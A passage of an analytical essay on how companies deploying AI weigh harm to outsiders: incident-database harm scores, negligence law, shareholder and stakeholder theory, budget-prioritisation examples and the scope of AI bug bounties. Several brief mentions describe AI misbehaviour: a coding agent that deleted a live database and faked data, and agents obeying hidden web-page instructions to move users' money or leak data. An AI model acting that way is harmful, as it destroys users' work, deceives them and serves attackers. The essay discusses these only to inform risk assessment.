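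The near absence of "subjects" is more surprising. These are people whom a system targets and who have little control over it, such as patients, students and immigrants. Michigan's claimants would fit that description well. Perhaps the annotators filed such people under users or vulnerable groups, since the categories overlap. The repository may also receive few of these cases, because people often don't know that a computer made the decision about them.

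Vei and colleagues then calculated a score, called AIH, for each type of harm. They ranked the nine groups of victims by how serious it is when AI harms them, from artists and content creators at 1, through business at 3 and users at 6, to the general public at 9. With nine groups, their formula reduces to

AIH = (average rank of the victims − 0.5) / 9.

If six annotations concern users and four concern the general public, the average rank is 7.2 and the score is about 0.74. Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85. Physical harms scored 0.73, and financial and business harms scored lowest, at 0.51.

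These scores depend on who was hurt and ignore how badly, so a worker's death counts as a 5 while a minor annoyance to a passer-by counts as a 9. Vei and colleagues call their ranking illustrative and let others substitute their own. They found that small changes to it, up to five swaps of neighbouring groups, hardly changed the order of the harms. With the most extreme rankings, though, the score for physical harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. Someone has to rank the groups before the calculation starts, so it can't settle whose harm matters most, and the counts of victims are more useful than the scores.

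The counts are also biased, because they reflect how often people reported a harm, not how often AI causes it, and they predate the spread of agents that can delete a company's database. Other collections have different gaps. George Washington University's database of AI litigation covers only disputes that reached a court. A vulnerability database would include EchoLeak, which has no known victims, but probably not the Raine case.

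The OECD's incident monitor relies on news reports and automated classification, which can introduce mistakes. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) still describes permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered his data. Human judgement also varies. Vei and colleagues cite research in which curators of the AI Incident Database often rated the severity of the same incident differently.

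Vei and colleagues deleted up to 80% of the annotations at random to see whether missing data would change their results. The highest and lowest types of harm stayed the same. This suggests that the sample is large enough, but real gaps aren't random, since companies tend not to disclose their own losses.

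## Whether a deployer should count outsiders' harm as its own

Incident records help to identify who gets hurt, but a company that runs an AI system still has to decide how much those people's losses should matter when it chooses what to fix. The case for counting outsiders' harm for its own sake has four premises:

1. A harm of a given size matters equally whoever bears it.
2. Whoever imposes a risk on others must give their harm its due weight in deciding on precautions.
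3. Deploying an AI system imposes risks on users and third parties.
4. A method that counts outsiders' harm only by its cost to the organization does not give it due weight.

The organization should therefore not rely on such a method alone to choose its precautions. A company that accepts this could still use FAIR to set its budget or buy insurance.

### Favouring your own

Few people live as if everyone's harm mattered equally. A father who pays for his daughter's piano lessons could have spent the money on malaria treatment for a stranger's child, but hardly anyone would call him wicked. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes duties that are strongest towards our own children, weaker towards the neighbours' children and weaker still towards strangers, though we probably owe strangers something. Perhaps a company may favour its owners and staff over outsiders in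 the same way.

The permission to favor people close to us is mainly about whom to help. It doesn't allow a father to race past another school at 60 miles an hour to get his daughter to her lesson on time. A company that deploys a faulty chatbot is more like this speeding father than one who is generous to his daughter, because the company creates the danger itself.

A deployer could also use partiality to dismiss harm to people nobody has identified yet, who would include nearly all of a chatbot's future victims. Hansson mentions partiality toward identified people as a possible defence of societies that spend far more on rescuing trapped miners than on preventing the same number of deaths among unknown people, but he points out that the suffering seems the same in both cases. Not knowing in advance who would be harmed is also a weak excuse for a company that causes the harm.

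Still, partiality does weaken the claim that harm matters equally whoever bears it. Let w be the weight a company gives to outsiders' harm, as it was for the landlord and the tenant's furniture, so that the company counts

D + wH.

Equal concern means that w is 1, but a company that may favour its own interests could choose a lower figure. Unlike the pass-through share, r, w doesn't depend on whether the victims sue. In the washing-machine example, the flaw that floods customers' kitchens comes first at any w above about 12.7%, so even a company that valued its customers' money at a quarter of its own would fix that flaw first. The conclusion therefore doesn't require equal weight, only that outsiders' harm has substantial weight of its own.

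### Losses that wrong nobody

Some losses to outsiders deserve no weight. Suppose a chain of DIY shops has a chatbot that recommends screws and wall plugs so well that a rival shop loses $200,000 of trade. The loss is real, but the rival has no fair complaint against the chain.

In *Harm to Self*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg (1986) distinguishes harm as a setback to someone's interests from harm as a wrong, meaning a violation of someone's rights. A boxer who loses a fair fight has suffered a setback but no wrong. Someone who walks across your field without damaging anything may have wronged you without setting back your interests. When he considers what the state may make criminal, Feinberg counts only harms that are both.

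A deployer could use the same test to decide what belongs in H. It would leave out sales lost to fair competition and benefits correctly refused to ineligible people. But if it counted as a wrong only what a court would make it pay for, it would be back to derivative counting. Hansen, whom a Social Security employee wrongly told she was ineligible, would then have suffered no wrong. Feinberg can't mean only existing legal rights, because he uses the idea of a wrong to work out what the law should be.

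### What Learned Hand's formula requires

American negligence law has a well-known account of what it means to give due weight to harm to other people. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a sunken barge that Judge Learned Hand decided for the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court.

In January 1944, six barges broke loose from a New York pier after a tug's crew had adjusted their mooring lines. One of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom, and it sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but the man in charge of the barge had left 21 hours earlier and nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

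Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for its own loss. To do so, he considered what an owner must do to protect other vessels from a barge that might break away. He named three variables: the probability that she breaks away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for not taking a precaution if

B < P × L.

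Hand put no figures into the formula, but he observed that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour. The court concluded that someone should have been aboard during working hours, and the owner bore a third of the damage from the sinking.

L in this formula includes loss to other people. *Does Risk to Oneself Increase the Care Owed to Others?* (Cooter and Porat, 2000) quotes an earlier case about a car accident, in which Hand wrote of the likelihood that someone's conduct "will injure others".

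Suppose 10,000 people a year ask the DIY chain's bot how to put up a shelf. One time in 500, it recommends a plug too weak for the wall, and the shelf falls and does $2,500 of damage. The chain could add a program that checks each recommendation against the manufacturers' load tables. The check would cost $24,000 a year, or $2.40 per question, and would cut the failures to one in 2,500.

The check doesn't remove the risk completely, so P should be the reduction in probability, which is 0.2% − 0.04% = 0.16%. For each question,

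P × L = 0.0016 × $2,500 = $4.00.

The check costs $2.40 per question and prevents an average of $4.00 in damage, so the chain ought to add it. Suppose, though, that only one victim in ten gets compensation and the chain has no other losses. The check then saves the chain only $0.40 per question, so a method that counted only the chain's own costs would reject it. Over a year without the check, the chain would save $24,000 and pay $4,000 in extra claims, while 16 more shelves would fall and do $40,000 of damage.

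Courts tend to make the opposite omission, leaving out the harm that people risk to themselves. Cooter and Porat describe a driver, John, whose seat belt is broken. Slowing from 30 to 25 miles per hour would lose him time worth 100 and reduce the expected harm by 75 to himself and by 75 to others. He should slow down, because doing so prevents 150 of expected harm in total. But he won't do it for his own sake, since he would save himself only 75, and a court that counts only the 75 for others won't find him negligent. Cooter and Porat want courts to count both kinds of harm. Similarly, a company would have no reason to make a $100,000 fix that saved it and its customers $75,000 each if it counted only its own losses and the court counted only the customers'. Using D + H would justify the fix, because it includes both losses.

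Outsiders can also bear part of the burden of a precaution. Perry (2024) points out that quieter factory equipment may lead to layoffs or higher prices, and that a news site that waits to confirm the details before naming alleged swindlers may leave them free to cheat more people. If the DIY chain switched its bot off, some customers would guess which plug to use, and their shelves might fall too. That harm belongs in B, much as CIS RAM scores the burden of a remedy as well as the risk it reduces.

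The formula is an idealization even in American courts. *Misalignments in Tort Law* notes that most states' model jury instructions don't contain it, although courts often compare burden and risk in some way. The formula is also a legal test, so it can't prove anything about morality by itself. But it is hard to think of a plausible account of due weight that lets the chain ignore $40,000 of damage because most of the victims won't claim.

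### Friedman and the manager's duty to owners

A manager might reply that this is the wrong way to spend the shareholders' money. In *Friedman's Principle, 50 years Later*, Zingales traces the argument over whether companies should serve only their shareholders back to at least the early 1930s, when Adolf Berle and E. Merrick Dodd took opposite sides in the *Harvard Law Review*. The economist Milton Friedman later wrote the best-known defence of the shareholders' side.

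Friedman (1970), in *The Social Responsibility of Business is to Increase its Profits*, starts from the fact that a manager works for the owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible. One of his examples is a manager who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify. Friedman argues that this manager is taxing the shareholders and deciding how to spend the proceeds, though nobody elected him to do either. He adds that the manager may spend the money badly, since knowing how to run a company doesn't make someone an expert on social problems, and that he is free to do good with his own money.

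This is a serious objection to asking managers to improve the world in general, but it is a weaker excuse for the DIY chain. Friedman's manager must follow the rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom", and must compete without deception or fraud. Elrick and Thies complain that people reduce his argument to its headline. If negligence law requires the check on wall plugs, a manager who skips it because few victims will sue breaks one of the rules Friedman accepts. A company that knows its bot recommends plugs that are too weak, and keeps offering the advice, also comes close to deceiving its customers.

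The comparison with taxation can also count against skipping the check. By skipping it, the manager saves the shareholders $20,000 a year after paying claims, but leaves the victims, who didn't elect him either, $36,000 worse off after compensation.

Friedman also says that the manager of a non-profit hospital or school should aim to provide its services rather than make a profit, and that an individual proprietor may spend his own money as he likes. A benefits office exists to pay eligible people, so Friedman's argument doesn't justify ignoring the claimants whom its bot turns away.

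Stakeholder theory, which the business scholar R. Edward Freeman did most to develop, rejects the idea that managers answer only to owners. *Stakeholder Theory and "The Corporate Objective Revisited"* (Freeman, Wicks and Parmar, 2004) argues that managers must take account of the legitimate interests of anyone who can affect the business or be affected by it. It holds that shareholders have rights too, but that these can be overridden and don't excuse violating the rights of others. *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Create Value for Stakeholders*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article by supporters of the theory, adds that courts have given companies a lot of flexibility in balancing these interests.

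The theory specifies whom managers should consider but not how much each person's harm should count. According to the same article, there is no single formula for this, so a manager could follow the theory by briefly considering the owners of fallen shelves and then doing nothing.

Much of the case for stakeholder theory is also derivative. Freeman and colleagues argue that companies do better when customers, suppliers and communities gain from the relationship, because otherwise these people may leave or press for regulation. *Must Milton Friedman Embrace Stakeholder Theory?* (2014) therefore objects that Freeman's position keeps the core of Friedman's, since profit is still the goal. The objection is fair to that part of the case, but it doesn't apply to the claim about rights. If a chatbot falsely accuses a stranger of fraud, she has no relationship with the company to leave, and she has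 been wronged even if the company loses no money.

Friedman's view therefore allows the narrower conclusion that a manager must take the precautions that law and ethical custom require, even if no one enforces them, so the manager can't decide based on the company's own costs alone. Whether he should go further at the owners' expense remains disputed.

### Leaving the price to the law

A more sophisticated defence of derivative counting is that the law should set the price of harm and companies should respond to it, as in Shavell's ideal case. Every company then faces the same price, which matters because a shop that pays for a check its competitors skip may lose business to them.

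This defence is related to the argument that firms should maximize profit because that works best for society. Hussain (2012) traces this argument to the economist Michael Jensen, and some trace it back to Adam Smith. Hussain replies that people have a personal sphere in which they needn't do what is best for society. This reply is also a weak objection to requiring a company always to minimize everyone's total losses. But a personal sphere can't sensibly include a right to injure people, such as by dropping shelves on them.

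*Shareholder Wealth Maximization and Social Welfare* challenges the argument on its own utilitarian terms and finds only a weak link between making shareholders rich and making society better off. For AI systems, one obvious gap is that the law often doesn't make deployers pay for harm to outsiders, as with the benefits bot's wrong answers.

Dividing the work also requires somebody to measure the harm. The DIY chain has the logs, so it can find out how many people asked about shelves and what the bot told them, but a legislator can't. If the chain never looks because the damage costs it almost nothing, courts and legislators will have little evidence that it pays too little for the harm, and that probably won't change.

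So even someone who thinks companies should respond only to legal prices has reason to want them to record outsiders' harm at its full size to the victims. This doesn't mean that companies must give the harm any particular weight when they choose precautions. Recording it does have a cost to the company, since good records help victims to sue. A manager who cares only about profit may therefore prefer not to keep records, which is a reason for the law to require them. But that preference doesn't show that the division of labour can work without them.

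### What users and bystanders agree to

Deploying a chatbot might not impose a risk on people who choose to use it. A customer who reads that the DIY chain's bot can make mistakes, and asks it about shelves anyway, has arguably accepted the risk. For such cases, Feinberg uses the old legal maxim that one cannot be wronged by "that to which one consents".

How much this excuses the chain depends on what she knew and whether she could refuse. If she saw only a notice that the bot "may make mistakes", she wouldn't know that it often gets plasterboard wrong, or that the chain has known this since March. She could at least ask a shop assistant instead, but a benefits claimant may have no real alternative to a bot if nobody answers the office's telephone.

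Third parties haven't agreed to anything, so if the shelf falls on a visiting friend's foot, it doesn't matter what notice the host read. Suppose that $1.00 of the $4.00 of expected harm per question falls on such visitors. If the customers had fully consented to their own $3.00, only the $1.00 would count, and the $2.40 check would no longer be required. Valid consent from customers can therefore change whether a precaution is required, but harm to third parties still counts. Weil draws a similar distinction in law in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*. He would keep the Hand formula for people who deal voluntarily with whoever injures them, but give strangers broader protection.

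Getting consent from every third party would be impossible. Hansson points out that if everyone had a veto over risks, you could stop me from driving in your town and I could stop you from heating your house with coal. He starts instead from a right not to be exposed to risk through other people's actions, and looks for the conditions that override it.

Hansson rejects the rule that a risk is acceptable if its total benefits outweigh it, because this lets one person suffer for another's gain. But if the benefits had to go to the person at risk, a pedestrian could object to every car whose journey was of no use to her. He therefore allows people to exchange risks, so that she accepts some danger from other people's cars and factories while they accept some from hers. Because the exchange could still heavily favour one class over another, he also requires it to be fair. His preliminary rule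 is that the risk must be part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

The friend with the broken foot probably benefits from cheap, quick advice like everyone else, so the rule might permit the DIY chain's bot if the chain takes reasonable care. Michigan's automated fraud accusations look much worse, since honest claimants bore nearly all the risk of a false accusation and got little in return. The rule is still vague about what counts as equitable. Steigleder thinks, in *Risk and Rights*, that attempts to decide which risks are acceptable, given people's rights, are still only sketches.

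On Hansson's view, adding up everyone's losses may also not be enough. He imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. The only competent repairman could stop it, but with a 90% chance of dying. Releasing the gas instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected toll is 0.9 deaths if the repairman goes and 10 if the gas is released, yet Hansson thinks a rational person might refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him. You may well disagree, given about nine more expected deaths. But if Hansson is right, a benefits office couldn't justify ruining a few innocent claimants just by showing that the savings were larger. It would have to count their harm and also consider whether it was treating each of them fairly.

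### When the company pays for nearly everything

Derivative counting, in which a company counts harm to outsiders only as far as it costs the company, does not give outsiders too little weight if the law makes the company pay for nearly all the harm it causes. The DIY chain, for instance, would add the check if it had to pay for more than 60% of the harm, even if it gave no weight to its customers' welfare.

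The premise therefore needs an exception for harms with a high enough pass-through share. A company claiming the exception should have to show that it applies to the harm in question. That may be possible for broken wrists in Europe, but it is unlikely for lost benefits in the United States. The company would also need a decent estimate of H, which is another reason to record outsiders' harm.

Even under perfect negligence law, victims bear some of the losses. After the DIY chain adds the check, four shelves a year still fall and do $10,000 of damage, and the chain owes nothing because it has taken reasonable care. Weil argues that people who escape liability this way will do too much of the risky activity. The chain has no reason to count the remaining damage when it decides whether to offer the bot in ten more countries or replace it with something safer, such as a printed chart. Weil compares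 this to choosing between a large SUV and a small car, since even a careful SUV driver is more likely to kill a pedestrian in a collision.

Negligence law can also lead a company to produce too little. Weil cites the example of a factory that can prevent all harm from its pollution by raising its smokestack for $120. At low output, it earns $1,000 and does $110 of harm, so raising the smokestack isn't worth the cost and the factory owes nothing. At high output, it earns $1,100 and would do $130 of harm, so it would have to raise the smokestack and would keep only $980. The factory therefore keeps its output low. But after subtracting the harm, low output is worth only $890 to society, while high output with the taller smokestack is worth $980.

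If the factory had to pay for all harm, however careful it was, it would choose the better option. This strict liability comes closest to making derivative counting harmless, at least when the victims couldn't have done much to protect themselves. Under a negligence rule, a company that looks only at its own costs can take the right precautions and still make the wrong decision about whether to deploy the system.

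### Whether an AI system may favour its principal

People who build AI agents face a similar question about partiality. A lawyer argues for her client even if the other side deserves to win, and a doctor spends an hour with her own patient while a sicker stranger waits elsewhere. Perhaps an AI agent may favor its principal in the same way.

Suppose a tenant asks an AI agent to negotiate her rent. If the agent gave the landlord's money the same weight as hers, it might reveal that she could afford another $200 a month, and she would be foolish to use such an agent. It seems fine for the agent to keep that information private and push for a low rent, especially if the landlord has his own agent. Each side then has an advocate, which is roughly why people accept partiality in lawyers.

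But a lawyer may not present evidence she knows is false, and a doctor may not take a kidney from one patient without consent to save another. Their roles let them help the person they serve more than they help others, but not wrong others to do it. The tenant's agent may therefore keep quiet about her budget, but may not invent a rival offer or threaten to report the landlord for a crime he didn't commit. In the terms used for OpenAI's Model Spec, the tenant has authority over the agent, while the landlord has only standing, which her authority doesn't cancel.

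Cases where the agent would only be staying silent are harder to judge. Suppose an agent is handling the sale of a house and learns that the boiler leaks carbon monoxide. The seller tells it not to mention this. An agent should usually keep a client's information confidential, but the buyer's family could die. Feinberg argues that requiring people to make easy rescues is sometimes as reasonable as forbidding them to cause harm, and a warning would take one sentence. The agent could first ask the seller to fix the boiler or tell the buyer, and if the seller refuses, it should at least stop helping with the sale. The question of whether it should also disobey the seller and warn the buyer raises the same doubts about its judgement as the case of the factory's solvents.

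There are reasons to allow AI agents less partiality than lawyers. A court has a judge and usually an advocate on each side, while many people who deal with a company's agent have neither. One aggressive lawyer can hurt a limited number of opponents, but if 100,000 landlords used the same aggressive agent against tenants who had no agent of their own, it could raise rents across a city. The usual defence of partiality, that the system as a whole treats people fairly, would then no longer apply.

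It can also be unclear whom the agent serves. A customer who asks the DIY chain's bot about shelves probably thinks it is on her side, though the chain pays for it and writes its instructions. A human adviser in that position would have to disclose the conflict of interest. The bot could reasonably recommend the chain's own brand of wall plug if it says whose brand it is, but not a weaker plug because the chain makes more money on it.

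## Setting priorities when the two harm models disagree

A company that accepts a duty to count harm to outsiders still has to decide what to fix first, because it can rarely afford to fix everything at once. Suppose a travel website has $200,000 to spend this year on five known faults in its chatbot. People can trick the bot into revealing staff passwords. It sometimes gets stuck overnight and runs up a computing bill. It tells some travellers who need a visa that they don't, so airlines turn them away. It falsely tells people that certain small hotels have bedbugs. It occasionally shows one customer another customer's passport details.

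The figures below are invented. As before, D is the company's direct loss, H is the harm to outsiders and r is the pass-through share. All figures except r are in thousands of dollars a year.

| Risk | D | H | r | Cost of fixing | D + rH | D + H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | 300 | 50 | 0.5 | 60 | 325 | 350 |
| Runaway computing bill | 200 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong advice to users | 10 | 900 | 0.1 | 120 | 100 | 910 |
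| False claims about non-users | 5 | 200 | 0.1 | 40 | 25 | 205 |
| Leaked customer records | 250 | 400 | 0.3 | 80 | 370 | 650 |

We assume that each fix removes its risk completely. Under derivative counting (D + rH), the site does best by fixing the credentials, the computing bill and the records leak, which costs $190,000 and averts $1.2 million of total harm. Under direct counting (D + H), the best plan still fixes the records leak, but it fixes the wrong advice instead of the other two problems. This plan costs the full $200,000 and averts $1.56 million.

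The plan that prevents more harm is worse for the site. It prevents an extra $850,000 of harm to outsiders, but the site bears $490,000 more in direct losses and saves only $65,000 in compensation and similar costs. A manager responsible for the site's accounts would therefore see a net cost of $425,000 a year.

Even an unlimited budget wouldn't end the disagreement. Fixing the wrong advice costs $120,000 and saves the site only $100,000, while fixing the false claims costs $40,000 and saves it $25,000. A site that counted only its own costs would therefore fix neither. Under direct counting, all five fixes are worth more than they cost.

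### How much weight changes the plan

The site could also choose something in between and count D + wH, with w again the weight on outsiders' harm. In thousands of dollars, fixing the credentials, the bill and the records leak is then worth

750 + 450w,

and fixing the wrong advice and the records leak is worth

260 + 1,300w.

The two plans are equal when w is about 0.58, and no other affordable plan beats both at any weight from 0 to 1. So the site could value travellers' money at half its own and still spend its budget exactly as a selfish company would. In the washing-machine example, a weight of about 0.13 changed which flaw came first. The threshold is much higher here because fixing the wrong advice is expensive and displaces two other fixes.

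Many teams sort the risks by size and work down the list until the money runs out, without comparing plans. A team that did this would switch to fixing the wrong advice at a weight of only about 34%, when that risk becomes larger than the stolen credentials. Between 34% and 58%, this method gives outsiders more protection than the site's own weight justifies, because it ignores what each fix costs.

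The estimate of H also matters, and the site probably knows H much less precisely than its computing bill. Under direct counting, the wrong advice stays in the best plan as long as it does more than $545,000 of harm to users, so the true harm could be almost 40% below the $900,000 estimate without changing the decision. Finding out whether a harm is above some figure is often easier than measuring it exactly.

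### What the totals hide

Compensation is easy to count twice. The records leak causes $400,000 of harm, of which $120,000 comes back to the site as a cost. If that $120,000 is all compensation, an accountant might reasonably include it in the site's losses, which raises D to $370,000. Adding the full $400,000 of harm then gives $770,000, which counts the $120,000 twice. The correct total is $650,000, made up of the site's $370,000 and the $280,000 that customers never recover. The mistake doesn't change the best plan here, but it overstates risks whose victims are good at getting compensation, and those victims need the least help.

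Some harms have no obvious price. A hotel owner can estimate how many bookings she lost because of the bedbug story, but not what it was worth to be believed by her neighbours. If the site leaves that harm out of H because nobody can price it, the harm counts as zero.

Vei and colleagues propose ranking harms by severity when there are no reliable numbers. They argue that numerical severity scores are often arbitrary, and that cyber risk analysts have produced repeatable priorities from rankings alone. The site can use a ranking to decide whether a false accusation is worse than a missed flight, but not whether it is worse than ten missed flights or worth $40,000 to prevent.

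The site could instead work out how large the unpriced harm would have to be to change the plan. Fixing the false claims, the credentials and the records leak costs $180,000. Under direct counting, these fixes become the best plan if the false claims do at least $355,000 more harm than the register shows. If the claims affect four owners a year, that is almost $89,000 of distress each, on top of their lost bookings. People will disagree about whether this is plausible, but the choice of plan depends on the answer.

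Governments routinely put a monetary value on preventing deaths. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million per life for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and incomes have risen. This figure, called the value of a statistical life, is meant for small risks spread over many people and doesn't justify killing a particular person for that amount. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

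Suppose the bot also tells 2,500 travellers a year that they don't need malaria tablets, and this gives each of them an extra 1 in 50,000 chance of dying. That is 0.05 expected deaths, worth

0.05 × $14.2 million = $710,000 a year.

The harm from wrong advice then rises from $900,000 to $1.61 million, and the weight at which the site should fix it falls from 58% to about 31%. In most years nobody would die, so a site that looked only at last year's complaints would miss most of the increase in harm.

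The monetary values that officials assign to harm also depend on judgements about whose lives are at stake. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's, but dropped it in February 2026, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The notice cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had objected that there was "no sound rationale" for the approach. A manufacturer using the doubled figure would have given a dangerous fault in a talking doll twice the priority of an equally dangerous fault in a kitchen gadget.

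A total doesn't show how many people share the harm either. Suppose the $900,000 from wrong advice falls on 4,500 travellers who lose $200 each, while the $200,000 from false claims falls on four hotel owners who lose $50,000 each. Most of the travellers will be annoyed for a week, but an owner could lose her business. If a dollar lost by an owner counts for at least 2.8 times as much as a dollar lost by a traveller, the site should fix the credentials, the records leak and the false claims, rather than the wrong advice. A factor of 2.8 doesn't seem too high for someone close to ruin.

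Averages also hide rare disasters. The records leak could cost the site $250,000 every year, or $25 million once a century. The register would show the same D for both, but a site with $5 million in assets would go bankrupt in the bad year and couldn't compensate its customers in full. Nobody has a century of records on chatbots, so the average would be mostly guesswork. Frontier frameworks use severe-harm thresholds partly because of problems like these.

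Finally, the rows may not be independent. A stolen staff password could give access to customer records, so fixing the credentials might also prevent some of the leaks. Ghosh and colleagues therefore assess a whole system's risk from the risks of its components, including how one failure can cause another. In one of their examples, an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions to transfer funds and obeys them, and the user loses the money.

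### Four ways to choose

A single weighted score is the simplest remedy. The site picks a weight for outsiders' harm, perhaps with extra weight for deaths and financial ruin, and ranks every risk or plan on the same scale. This is consistent, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But the choice of weight can decide the result. A manager who prefers to fix the computing bill could set the weight at 0.55 instead of 0.6, and it would be hard to prove that choice wrong.

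With one score, a large enough saving can also outweigh any harm. Even if the site gave outsiders' harm full weight and used DOT's figure, a saving of $15 million a year would justify leaving a fault unfixed that killed one customer a year. A transport planner might defend a similar trade-off because the same public gets both the savings and the risk, but here the site would get the savings while its customers bore the risk of death.

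Scoring harm separately for each group makes it harder to hide who is harmed. The site could have one column for itself, one for users and one for people who have never used it. If customers bear the outside harm from stolen credentials, stolen credentials are the largest risk in the site's column, at $300,000. Wrong advice is the largest risk for users, and false claims are the largest for non-users.

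With separate scores, the site still needs a way to compare the columns. Fixing the largest risk in each, as the site might do to be fair, would cost $220,000 and exceed the budget. It would also leave the records leak unfixed. That leak ranks second for both the site and its users, and it is the only risk the site would fix under both derivative and direct counting.

A floor is a minimum level of protection that must be kept however much money dropping it would save. For example, the site might adopt a rule that it must fix any known fault that makes the bot spread false claims about named people or businesses. A manager could then no longer leave such a fault unfixed on the grounds that the hotel owners rarely sue.

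With that floor, the site first spends $40,000 on the false claims. Under both ways of counting, the remaining $160,000 then goes to the credentials and the records leak, so the floor ends the disagreement. But on the register's original figures this plan averts only $1.205 million of harm, barely more than the selfish plan and $355,000 less than the best one. The floor protects the hotel owners partly by leaving the travellers less protected.

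If the floor were instead a promise that the site's advice would never expose anyone to more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, the malaria advice would break it. The site would have to spend $120,000 on fixing its wrong advice, leaving $80,000 for the records leak. Even a manager who otherwise counted only the site's own costs would end up with the same plan as direct counting.

Adopting both floors would cost $160,000 and leave too little for the records leak. Floors therefore work best when they are few and cover harms like death and serious injury. They also need to specify a probability, because almost any widely used system has some chance of contributing to a death. Like severe-harm thresholds, they exclude anything just short of the line, so the site would still need a way to rank the harms below it.

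The last remedy is to have separate teams with separate budgets. A security team would protect the site, and a safety team would protect everyone else. This ensures that somebody is responsible for protecting travellers and hotel owners, and that a month with many attacks on the site doesn't use up the money meant for that work.

However, if the site gives each team $100,000, neither can afford the $120,000 fix for wrong advice. Working alone, each team would fix the records leak. If the security team fixes it, the safety team would do best to fix the false claims and the credentials, and the two teams together would again avert $1.205 million in harm. With $80,000 for security and $120,000 for safety, they could carry out the best plan. Whoever divides the budget is therefore also deciding, perhaps without realizing it, how much weight to give harm to outsiders.

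Some faults also belong to both teams, such as when a web page makes an agent send away its user's money. Ghosh and colleagues tested one research assistant for both security attacks and harmful content, and released records of more than 10,000 runs. Joint testing like this makes each team less likely to assume the other has dealt with a fault.

The travel site would probably do best to combine these remedies. It could set a floor for deaths and serious injuries, rank everything else by D + H with extra weight for ruinous losses, and show the harm to each bearer next to the total. The managers would still have to make difficult judgements, but other people could see them.

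### What Google, Microsoft and OpenAI pay for

Large AI companies already have separate channels for different kinds of harm that outsiders report. One is a bug bounty, which pays researchers who find a fault and report it privately.

In October 2025, Google set up a dedicated bounty for its AI products that combined rewards for security flaws with rewards for abuse, meaning ways to misuse a product against people. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) say people should report "content-based safety concerns" through the in-product feedback feature, which isn't part of the bounty. They say this records details such as the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. That is a sensible reason, since a wrong answer may depend on the whole conversation and there may be no single line of code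 to repair.

SecurityWeek reports that Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for one that steals sensitive data. These amounts depend on what happens to the victim and on the type of product, not on what the attack would cost Google. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that bonuses can raise the maximum to $30,000 and that model theft and help with phishing also qualify. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* notes that hallucinations, such as an invented visa rule, do not qualify.

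Some of the exclusions predate the dedicated bounty. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which previously covered AI products, ruled out harmful answers that were already available online and sent copyright complaints to a separate channel.

One practical reason to keep a bounty narrow is the volume of reports. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty, which is separate from its AI bounty. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, attributes the pause to a surge in automated submissions, many of them invalid. Some AI-generated reports described bugs that didn't exist. If Google also paid for every wrong answer its models gave, the number of reports could be enormous.

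Microsoft's published severity scale for security flaws in its AI systems rates a flaw Critical if an attacker can use prompt injection to steal another user's data without that user doing anything. The rating drops one level, to Important, if the victim has to click something. EchoLeak would fit the Critical description.

The scale sometimes ranks harm to the company above harm to individuals. Copying a highly confidential model is rated Critical, but reconstructing someone's highly confidential record from the model's training data is rated only Important. One possible justification is that a stolen model affects far more than one record does, though a single record can matter a great deal to the person it describes.

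Microsoft treats harmful content differently, classifying reports about self-harm, hate speech, unfair treatment or help with weapons "without severity ratings". It decides whether these reports are in scope for investigation, considers context such as how detailed the model's response was, and invites reports about harm to society. But there is no common scale for comparing a serious self-harm case with a data leak rated Important. The category for false information requires an intent to deceive, so an honest mistake about visas probably wouldn't fit it.

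OpenAI runs separate bounties for security and safety. The security bounty pays up to $100,000 for an exceptional critical flaw, or $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The safety bounty, introduced in March (OpenAI, 2026), covers problems that could cause real harm but don't count as security vulnerabilities. It paid up to $7,500 at launch (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*). The current security maximum, with bonuses, is about 23 times that amount.

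That ratio doesn't mean OpenAI cares 23 times as much about security as about safety. A security bounty has to attract people who could spend months looking for a flaw and could sell it to criminals instead, while nobody would pay much for a chatbot's mistake about visas. OpenAI also spends money on safety in other ways, such as testing models before release.

OpenAI's safety bounty covers hidden text that hijacks someone's agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. It also covers flaws that expose OpenAI's proprietary information, so even this program partly protects the company. Ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI decides case by case whether to reward reports of flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.

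OpenAI makes an exception for some dangers to society. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first vetted researcher to fully defeat the model's biology safeguards. That is more than three times the safety bounty's original maximum, and the harm would fall almost entirely on outsiders.

The table shows how the three companies would probably handle several kinds of report.

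| Report | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker steals another user's data through an AI product | Up to $15,000 before bonuses | Critical or Important | Eligible for payment |
| Someone copies the company's model | Eligible for payment | Critical, if the model is highly confidential | Eligible for payment |
| The model encourages self-harm | Product feedback | Can be in scope, with no severity rating | Case by case, if there is a specific fix |
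| An honest question gets a wrong answer | Product feedback | Probably out of scope | Usually not eligible |
| The model helps with biological weapons | Product feedback | Can be in scope, with no severity rating | Paid in special campaigns |

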